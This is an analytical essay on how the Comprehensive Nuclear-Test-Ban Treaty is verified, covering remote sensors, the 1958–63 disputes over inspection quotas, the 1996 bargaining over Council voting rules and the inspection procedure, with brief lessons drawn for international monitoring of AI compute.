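# Remote Monitoring and On-Site Inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and What They Suggest for Monitoring AI

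## The treaty, its two ways of checking, and the question they raise

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, for any purpose and in any environment. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and it opened for signature two weeks later. It has no lower threshold, so even a very small nuclear explosion violates it. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Subcritical experiments, which stop short of such a reaction, remain lawful.

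The treaty has never entered into force, so it does not yet legally bind any state. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 (the "Annex 2 states") have ratified it. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), each of these states formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time. CTBTO is the common name for the Preparatory Commission, the Vienna body of signatory states that builds and runs the treaty's verification system until the treaty enters into force.

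By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026). Tonga was the latest to ratify, completing the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, as the organisation announced in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Of the 44 Annex 2 states, 35 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, though it remains a signatory. The treaty cannot enter into force until all nine of these states have ratified it.

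States have nonetheless almost stopped testing. The CTBTO counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and it attributes all tests this century to North Korea. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, points out that without inspections a very small explosion at an old test site might escape notice, and a false accusation would be just as hard to disprove.

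### Four parts of verification

Article IV of the treaty provides four ways to check compliance. Together they should detect explosions anywhere and help states clear up ambiguous events, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, *Article IV*.

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is a network of remote sensors that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and sends the raw data and results to all signatories.

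Consultation and clarification is the diplomatic part. A state that suspects another should, where possible, first try to settle the matter with that state or through the organisation, but it keeps its right to request an inspection. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024), this procedure has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections.

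An on-site inspection is a search of a suspected test area by an international team. Its sole purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that might help identify who set it off. A state may request one only after the treaty enters into force, and a 51-member Executive Council, which does not exist yet, would then vote on the request.

Confidence-building measures are voluntary. States report large chemical blasts, such as those in mines, so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests and so that analysts can calibrate the stations against a known event.

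Thirty years on, the sensors and the data centre run every day, in what the Preparatory Commission calls provisional operation. No inspection has taken place outside an exercise. The same states negotiated both in the same text, and the puzzle is why only remote monitoring is in operation. The answer matters beyond nuclear testing because several proposals for restraining advanced AI rely on monitoring compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. These proposals raise the question of whether remote monitoring can win states over before any binding agreement exists.

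### Intrusiveness and participation

Intrusiveness is how much a verification measure reveals to outsiders, or lets them enter, beyond what they need to check the rule. The treaty requires its organisation to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible", to request only necessary data and to protect what it learns about civil and military sites (Article II of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022)). Entry and exposure usually go together, but a satellite may photograph a great deal without entering a site, and an instrument inside a factory may reveal very little if it measures only one thing.

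Participation is a looser word, and much of the confusion about the CTBT comes from using it for different acts:

- A state signs. This makes it a member of the Preparatory Commission and entitles it to the network's data.
- It ratifies, and so accepts the treaty's obligations from the day of entry into force.
- It pays its share of the budget. A signatory that has not paid in full within a year loses its vote. Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, put collection above 90 percent in both 2022 and 2023, though many states are in arrears, some of them for years.
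- It hosts stations. Eighty-nine states have this role, and by mid-2023 fifty of them had signed the facility agreements that ease customs and taxes on equipment.
- It sends data. A finished station is of no use to Vienna if the government keeps the recordings at home.
- It admits inspectors, which the treaty has not yet required of anyone.

A government can do some of these without doing the others. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it has donated software that the data centre is now using as the basis for rebuilding its analysis system.

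### The transparency–security trade-off

A state that means to keep a promise may still have good reason to refuse to let others check it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the most developed explanation. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure a rival, but what it reveals may also help that rival in a war or an arms race. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn where the base is weak.

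Coe and Vaynman put this into a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Suppose first that the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, which they call a closed deal. Let λ be the chance that one period's secret arming succeeds, τ the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S the total that the two sides save by having a deal, and δ the weight they give to the next period. Secret arming costs k. If it works, the cheat can expect W; if the deal collapses into punishment, it gets V. A deal can hold if

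δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the reward a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered (successful arming becomes apparent on its own). The right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection raises the left side without changing the right, so a deal becomes possible at some minimum level of monitoring, called the transparency requirement.

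If the watcher's own intelligence falls short of that minimum, the other state can open itself up, for instance by admitting inspectors. But more openness gives the watcher a greater military advantage, and at some point it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. The security requirement is that openness stay below that point. If the minimum for transparency is higher than the maximum for security, no level of monitoring can meet both requirements, and the two states keep arming. If openness gives no military advantage, the two states in the model always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

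The historical cases fit the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. They failed to limit air and land forces, which did need inspections, partly because the British Admiralty feared that visitors would discover how low its stocks were. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer test, because the weapons and the parties stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. An early American proposal for inspections anywhere and at any time alarmed the Soviet government and eventually the American government too. The plan that succeeded gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

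But other things had also changed by 1987. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* opens with the same treaty and stresses a different cause: political upheaval in each country made the other less sure of its old assumptions, and so more willing to risk an agreement with strong monitoring. The two accounts are compatible, but together they mean that the missile treaty is not clear evidence for the trade-off alone. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for an estimated 40 percent or so of two centuries of military spending, which shows that the cases were large but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

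The trade-off is more severe when a weapon is small, quickly made or easily disguised, because it then calls for closer inspection. It is also more severe when a state's other secrets sit near what is being inspected, because the state has more to lose. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) measures these two factors across 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Agreements hardly ever emerged where the uses were hard to tell apart and the technology was widely integrated. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is specialised, and states have accepted demanding inspections of it.

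*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) distinguishes monitoring that works without the watched state's consent, which avoids the trade-off, from monitoring that needs consent. The second kind is easier to accept when the watched state can verify exactly what the instrument collects, a property Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Human inspectors offer little of it, and may carry out informative material such as dust on their shoes. The article cites the IMS as an example of monitoring without consent. That description fits a station that detects an explosion in another country better than it fits a station inside the suspected country, which the government agreed to host and can stop from reporting.

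At a test site the trade-off looks harsher, because a government may be running lawful subcritical experiments where inspectors would want to search. Kimball recalls that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. With such a narrow measurement, visitors might confirm that no chain reaction occurred but learn little else.

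Writers on AI have drawn different conclusions from this argument. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better monitoring could make agreement harder. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same machines may serve commerce, research and the military, and clever analysis of even modest compliance records might reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute. The monitored state would then release less information, and the other side, now less certain, would ask for more. This is plausible, but there is no AI agreement yet to test it on. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that the trade-off makes AI arms control in general unlikely, but argues that controls on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would follow if both sides expected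 a race to be ruinous, because S would then be very large and weaker monitoring would be enough.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the CTBT's lopsided history is that states resist monitoring more the more it intrudes, so they accept remote sensors but balk at inspectors. If so, arguments over inspections should be mainly about espionage and access, and rules that shield sensitive places should reduce resistance. Governments should also be warier of a station near their own test site than of one on a distant island. The explanation would be weaker if states withheld data that expose almost nothing, or readily agreed to intrusive visits. For AI, it would suggest designing monitors that reveal as little as possible.

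Inspections may be idle for legal reasons rather than because they are intrusive. The signatories told the Preparatory Commission to build the sensors and operate them provisionally, but an inspection needs a request from a state party and a decision by a council, and neither is possible before the treaty enters into force. If this explanation is right, inspections would be idle even if every government welcomed them. It would also mean that everything the rules allow to start early has started and that everything else is waiting, even procedures as mild as formal consultation. However, negotiators wrote those rules, and they may have made inspections wait because they disliked the intrusion, in which case intrusion is still part of the cause. Only the negotiating record can separate the two explanations. If the law alone caused the delay, an AI agreement would need a clause that lets monitoring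 begin before the rest of the agreement takes effect.

The remaining explanation is that states' support depends on what they get in return. Sensor data help with tsunami warnings, tracking radioactive releases and research on the atmosphere and oceans. They also supplement a government's own intelligence on foreign tests, and they have these uses even if the treaty never enters into force. By contrast, an inspection team produces no information until there is an event to inspect. If this explanation is right, states will pay for and defend the parts that serve them, even if they do not intend to ratify. There will also be trouble wherever a government would give more than it receives, such as one whose stations record its own test site and whose national sensors already provide the information it wants about other states' sites. For AI, this would mean that a monitoring scheme has to offer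 its members information they want for their own purposes.

Signatories in Vienna already split between the legal and practical views whenever they discuss the budget. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some argue that the network is only provisional, meant to prove that it works, and that nobody should pay for its full upkeep until the treaty enters into force. Others reply that neglecting it now will cost much more later, and that the stations already produce useful data.

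## The quarrel over inspection numbers, 1958–1963

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. At the outset, the United States wanted a control system before it signed anything, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and argued that inspections without one would only help American spies, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the technical questions before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter but eventually agreed.

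### The experts' network

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Western scientists calculated that a network able to identify one-kiloton explosions anywhere in the world would need about 650 control posts. The Soviet delegation proposed about 100. After the West suggested aiming for five kilotons instead, both sides settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released. Each post might need some 30 specialists. The Soviet delegates also resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, but after several weeks they accepted flights over national territory in the host country's planes with foreign observers on board.

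The experts saw little difficulty in detecting tests in the air and the oceans, because sound waves, radio signals and debris would reveal them from far away. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so only seismic waves reveal it at a distance, and earthquakes produce those too. About ten earthquakes a day are as strong as the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957, the only underground explosion for which the experts had data.

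The experts accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. One clear downward first movement therefore marks an event as an earthquake. But background noise hides the first movement of a weak signal, and the experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations. They expected their network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small share of those near one kiloton.

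A good seismic reading could show that an event was an earthquake, but could not show that it was an explosion. The experts recommended inspections for events that could not be identified as earthquakes. They estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. For each one, a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The team would look for fresh shafts, tunnels and supply roads, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a sample of radioactive rock. The conference did not settle who would send the team. The West wanted every unidentified event to be inspected, whereas the Soviet Union wanted each inspection to be decided separately and subject to a veto.

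### The same data, two answers

American underground tests in October 1958 upset the agreement. In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet side that the network would identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would resemble five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling.

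Scientists from the three countries met again in late 1959 and split along national lines over the same recordings, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons, the two sides fitted these formulas:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The Americans put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at 3.65, and the Soviet scientists put it at 4.2. This small difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than slightly stronger ones. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually put the number at 3,000. The Soviet side had left out the smaller explosions and the stations at distances where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans had kept every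 reading. Barth found no evidence that the American scientists had been told to disagree or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments.

### Where the numbers came from

In February 1959 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested getting round the veto with a fixed number of inspections a year that nobody could block. By April the Soviet delegation seemed ready to give up its veto in exchange, but it regarded the size of the quota as "a political decision", according to *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva*, sent by the American diplomat Villard. The Western governments disagreed, and Edward Heath, answering for the British government in Parliament, insisted that the number must bear some relation to the number of unidentified events (Hansard, 1961).

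The positions on annual inspections in the Soviet Union then moved as follows:

| Period | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Every unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| February 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| July 1960 to mid-1961 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis | 12 to 20, then an unspecified lower number | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
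| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviet Union first gave the figure of three inspections on 26 July 1960, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966). Kennedy and Macmillan confirmed the final gap, between seven inspections and three, in a joint letter to Khrushchev (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

The American figure of 20 inspections was roughly 30 percent of the unidentified events expected in the Soviet Union each year above magnitude 4.75, the threshold for the ban that Washington was then proposing. But the 30 percent was a guess about how much risk of exposure would deter a cheat. The Soviet figure of three was not based on a similar calculation. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was offering a quota only to reach agreement.

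Better data explain part of the Western retreat. American researchers cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and by August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 of the year's events to remain unidentified. Inspecting 30 percent of those would have meant three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. The comparison is inexact because Washington had by then dropped the threshold and wanted to check smaller events as well. Still, the figure of seven did not come from a seismological calculation. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, calls both final numbers political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

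A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had said Washington might accept two to four inspections. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy explained that Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Soviet leaders therefore thought they had met the American terms, and felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* uses that word in recording what the American editor Norman Cousins heard in Moscow.

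The sides also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would be easy, but Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix a number until they knew how the inspections would work. In a joint letter in April 1963, they raised the idea of a quota spread over several years. According to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, press reports put the offer at 30 inspections in seven years, slightly more than four a year, though the letter contains no such figure.

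### Black boxes

Sealed automatic seismic stations seemed to offer a way to resolve the dispute. The US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, written in 1959, had already suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists revived the idea in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs. Sealing the instruments answered the old Western objection that a host country running its own stations could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake.

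That November the Soviet Union proposed these "black boxes" as a replacement for inspections. It soon named three sites and said foreign staff could help install the equipment. Kennedy replied that the sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so the stations would help detect events but would do little to identify earthquakes. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three. The Americans thought as few as seven stations might be enough, but the Soviet side was still offering three when the private talks ended on 31 January 1963. Even so, in April Kennedy and Macmillan described the difference over the stations as "fairly narrow".

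### The partial ban

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, and he dropped his earlier demand for a moratorium on them. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans made a last attempt at a comprehensive ban and brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were all away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to the narrower ban, and the three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August.

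The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It has no inspectors, monitoring network or control organisation. Each government relied on its own equipment to monitor the others from outside their territory, so the treaty covered the three environments where that seemed possible.

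### Obstacle or cover

The Soviet fear of espionage was a real obstacle to inspections. Moscow rejected a Western draft in August 1962 because it still provided for them, and had earlier insisted that none take place for the first four years. But fear of espionage does not explain why Moscow stopped at three inspections. If three were tolerable, four more would not have exposed much, and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* observed at the time that Moscow seemed to think three would do no harm. Moscow also stopped at three black boxes, which would have revealed much less than visiting inspectors, yet in 1960 it had offered to host 15 permanent, manned control posts when the United States demanded 21.

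The technical doubts were also real. When American scientists exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in December 1961, the seismic data placed it about 130 kilometres underground, although its true depth was about 350 metres. Under the criteria the Soviet side had proposed, an event at the estimated depth would have counted as an earthquake and escaped inspection.

But some of the people who raised such doubts did not want a ban on any terms. Johnson (2009) argues in *Unfinished Business* that scientists at the American weapons laboratories designed their studies of evasion to undermine Eisenhower's initiative. Yet Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, defended the decoupling theory to Soviet scientists in 1959. The theory was sound, but its practical importance was easy to exaggerate. By 1965, an American project to test it with a 100-ton nuclear explosion had spent more than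 its $3.2 million budget without starting on the cavity.

Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower and many of the negotiators, report that American opponents used demands for an enormous control organisation to work against a ban without attacking it openly. They think that Moscow might have refused any treaty with inspections, but that the United States never had a flexible enough policy to find out. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

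The Soviet and American militaries both wanted to keep testing. The Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in September 1961 with a series of tests it had obviously been preparing for some time. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support for the 1963 treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that confining Soviet tests to underground sites would prolong American superiority, according to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books (1970). The essay argues that the treaty merely moved the arms race underground.

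Later events offer a partial test of the two views. In the early 1960s seismologists discovered that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with deep waves of the same size. By comparing the two kinds of wave, they could identify many events that the old method had left in doubt. By the late 1960s monitoring met the standard Washington had wanted in 1963. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions; by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero. If unidentified earthquakes had been the main obstacle, a ban should then have been possible. Instead, six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963. The dispute over inspections helped to stop a comprehensive ban in 1963, but it cannot explain why governments kept testing for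 so long afterwards.

### Stations before a treaty

The same three governments tried again between 1977 and 1980. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to host ten sealed seismic stations, and the negotiators replaced compulsory inspections with requests that a suspected state could refuse if it gave reasons. The parties then disagreed over how many stations Britain should host. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the talks failed. Meanwhile, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body in Geneva, was working out how states could share seismic data.

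In the summer of 1986, American and Soviet seismologists set up three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. They did so under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, although no treaty required the stations. The Soviet Union was observing a 19-month moratorium on nuclear testing, so the instruments had no Soviet tests to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off the instruments during each explosion.

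## How the inspection rules were bargained, 1994–1996

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the treaty in January 1994, and inspections were the last issue it settled. For two years the diplomats responsible for the subject mostly discussed technical questions. John Zucca, a member of the American delegation, led a group of experts who listed the traces a secret explosion might leave, such as aftershocks, radioactive gases, fresh roads and debris, craters and underground cavities. The list was much like the one from the 1958 Conference of Experts, according to Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned for a test ban with Greenpeace. The delegations broadly agreed on what inspectors should look for but disagreed about who could send them, on what evidence, how soon, and what an inspected state could keep closed to them.

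They had reasons to put these questions off. Until the nuclear powers decided whether to ban even the smallest explosions, there was little pressure to settle how to verify compliance. Any answer would also affect defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which had secrets to protect.

Many of the negotiators had recently had the same argument over chemical weapons. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites "anytime, anywhere". In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, indicated that he would agree, which meant that the United States might have to admit inspectors itself. Washington then retreated, and in 1991 it proposed much weaker inspections. Some observers think the United States made the original offer for show and never expected the Soviet Union to accept it. Others think that American intelligence agencies and chemical companies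 began to object only once a treaty seemed likely.

### What each government wanted

The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly because aftershocks die away, some radioactive gases decay within weeks, and a country that cheated could hide roads and debris. The American delegation proposed an early, light inspection to collect this evidence, followed by a more intrusive one if doubts remained. The delegation also had to consider how the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Senate would judge the result. Britain and France shared the concern for speed but were more willing to compromise on voting and access.

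China, India and Pakistan saw inspections as a last resort and wanted compulsory consultation first. China feared espionage and interference in its internal affairs. It suggested up to three days of consultation, then up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. Inspectors could then stay for no more than 15 days, with a second visit of up to 30 days if necessary. Yet China's own experts pointed out that xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal an explosion, would disappear after two weeks. The United States argued for speed, but Pakistan replied that a well-hidden test might release hardly any gas and cause hardly any aftershocks, so there would be little reason to hurry.

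Israel usually stayed close to American positions, but on inspections it was closer to China. It feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. It wanted ten days of compulsory consultation and the right to exclude sensitive sites from the start. It also wanted the organisation's staff, rather than a rival government, to have the main right to request an inspection.

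Russia called inspections the most important part of the international verification system, but wanted them used only in exceptional cases. It proposed a single decision within seven days and a normal limit of 40 days on site. An inspected state could keep part of the area closed if it gave convincing evidence that this part had nothing to do with the suspicious event.

Israel's position is good evidence that intrusion itself mattered. Israel had no general dispute with its ally, the United States, over the treaty, but disagreed with it on the rules that might expose a particular site Israel wanted to protect.

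Some states also resisted much milder measures. Sweden wanted governments to report chemical explosions above 500 tonnes. Australia and Canada, which had large mining companies to consider, objected that a report would be useless unless an observer attended the blast. They suggested more openness at former nuclear test sites instead, but the nuclear powers opposed this.

### Red light and green light

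A "red light" rule lets an inspection go ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, while a "green light" rule requires the Council to vote to approve it first. Despite its name, the red light rule makes inspections easier, and the United States preferred it. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia wanted a green light rule.

The choice matters most when many members abstain. Suppose that 20 of the Council's 51 members support an inspection, 15 oppose it and 16 abstain. Neither side has the 26 votes needed for a simple majority, so the inspection goes ahead if stopping it takes a majority, but not if starting it does.

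Under a green light, the size of the required majority also determines how many members can block an inspection by abstaining, staying away or voting no:

| Green-light rule | Who proposed or supported it | Yes votes needed | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The chair's drafts of May and June 1996 | 26 | 26 |
| At least 30 votes | The final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Two-thirds | China, Israel and Russia | 34 | 18 |
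| Three-quarters | An alternative that India and Pakistan would also accept | 39 | 13 |

In February 1996 Iran and Australia each presented a complete model treaty. Their inspection rules were surprisingly similar, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*. Both made a short first inspection easy to start and required a two-thirds vote for anything more intrusive. Iran would have let the first inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected. Australia proposed that a request based on the treaty's own sensors go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it (a "red light"), and that a request based only on a government's intelligence need approval by a two-thirds majority (a "green light").

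### Whose evidence counts

Australia's proposal linked the vote to a separate dispute over national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools. Some delegations used the term only for equipment such as satellites and national seismic stations. Others feared it would also cover intercepted communications and reports from spies.

The United States wanted states to be able to request an inspection based on any kind of information. It pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme came to light in 1991, as proof that international monitoring was not enough on its own. Russia and most European states also saw an advantage in combining national and international data. A cheating state could study the public international network and design an explosion to evade it, but would find it harder to evade national sensors whose capabilities were secret.

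China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means altogether. Only a few states had advanced systems, and they could choose what to reveal and about whom. Both governments said they had already suffered from false American intelligence. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused the United States of appointing itself the "world police". Most non-aligned states were less absolute and mainly wanted to prevent abuse. Russia was willing to accept national data of the kind the treaty's sensors collected, but not intercepts or spies' reports.

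Several governments proposed compromises. France suggested giving national data a different weight from the network's data, and South Africa wanted the treaty organisation to evaluate national data. Israel proposed that states could share data from their national facilities with the International Data Centre. The United States rejected these compromises because American officials feared that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable.

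The chair of the negotiations, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, gave the United States most of what it wanted. A state may base an inspection request on the network's data, on relevant technical information from its own national technical means, or on both. It must have gathered its own information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", which Russia understood to rule out espionage, though the phrase does not mention it. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would rest on objective information and respect states' sovereignty.

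China accepted this and focused on the voting rule. This made sense because if another government could request an inspection based on its own intelligence, the Council's vote became the main protection against a false accusation. The Acronym Institute also expected Council members to find the network's data more persuasive, because they could examine it themselves.

### The deal over four votes

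Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 adopted the green light but required only a simple majority. The American delegation still thought this too strict but said it could accept it. Sha said China could not, arguing that the treaty elsewhere required a two-thirds majority for matters of substance and that sending inspectors into a country was plainly one of them. His argument had merit, since under the rules reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the Council decides procedural matters by a majority of all its members and substantive ones by two-thirds, unless the treaty specifies another rule.

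Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June, and the United States persuaded other governments to declare that text final. But in talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia had indicated they would accept a three-fifths majority. China lowered its demand from two-thirds to three-fifths, which left the United States isolated. China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July and announced a moratorium from the following day.

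American and Chinese diplomats negotiated directly in early August. Sha made clear that China would not sign without a higher threshold, and the United States gave way. The revised text of 14 August required "at least 30 affirmative votes", just under three-fifths of 51. Ramaker listed the amendment among procedural changes, but it was the only substantive change to the text of 28 June.

China had feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. If all 17 members voted together, they would need nine more votes to reach 26 and 13 to reach 30. The higher threshold gives some protection against a Western bloc, but no single state has a veto. To block an inspection, a suspected state would still need many other members to withhold their support.

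The requesting and suspected states may join the Council's discussion but may not vote. If both have seats, the 30 votes needed to approve an inspection must come from the other 49 members, so 20 of them can block it.

### One inspection, from request to report

Suppose sensors record a small shock near an old test site, and a neighbouring state suspects a nuclear explosion. Under the treaty and its Protocol (CTBTO, 2023), the neighbour can ask for an explanation, due within 48 hours, before it requests an inspection. This step is optional, although some states had wanted to make it compulsory.

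The request must give the estimated time, place and depth of the event, with margins of error, and include all the data behind the suspicion. It must also propose the boundaries of the inspection area on a map. The area must be a single piece of land no larger than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections* explains that the second limit prevents a state from asking to search, for example, a strip one kilometre wide and 1,000 kilometres long.

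The organisation's Director-General passes the request to the suspected state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which the state must provide within 72 hours. The Council has 96 hours from receiving the request to decide. If 30 members vote yes, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. The state gets at least 24 hours' notice before they arrive.

The team can have up to 40 people in the country at one time, and more during drilling. None may be a citizen of the requesting or inspected state. The requesting state may propose an observer, but the inspected state can refuse, and the inspection report must record the refusal. The inspectors must begin work in the area within 72 hours of entering the country. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the search begins nine days after the request. This is much faster than China proposed, but it doesn't include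 the time the requesting state spends analysing its data and preparing its case before the request.

#### The first 25 days

The inspection period starts when the Council approves the request, not when the team arrives. If the Council approves it on the fourth day and the team starts work on the ninth, the inspectors lose five of their first 25 days.

At this stage the inspectors may look for visible signs, take photographs and measure radiation. They may also collect samples of soil, water and gas, and set up seismometers to record aftershocks. They are entitled to fly over the area for 12 hours in total, with binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. Further flights need the inspected state's agreement, and the inspectors may use instruments that detect gamma radiation or map magnetic fields only on those flights.

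The team must send the Council a progress report by the 25th day. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, at least 26, vote within 72 hours to stop it. The negotiators therefore required one vote to start an inspection (a "green light") and another to stop it (a "red light"), which makes an inspection harder for a state to end than to prevent.

#### The later stages

If the Council lets the inspection continue past the 25-day stage, the team may use more intrusive methods. It can send seismic waves through the ground to look for cavities and broken rock, use ground-penetrating radar, and map variations in gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity. It can also ask to enter buildings if it shows that it cannot do the necessary work from outside. Before then, it may enter a building only to pass through to a mine, cavern or similar space whose entrance is inside.

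Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate vote. The team sends a proposal to the Council, which has 72 hours to decide, and at least 26 members must vote in favour. The inspection may last 60 days from its approval. The team can ask to extend it by up to 70 days, to a maximum of 130, which also needs at least 26 votes. If the team recommends finishing early, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the Council object within 72 hours.

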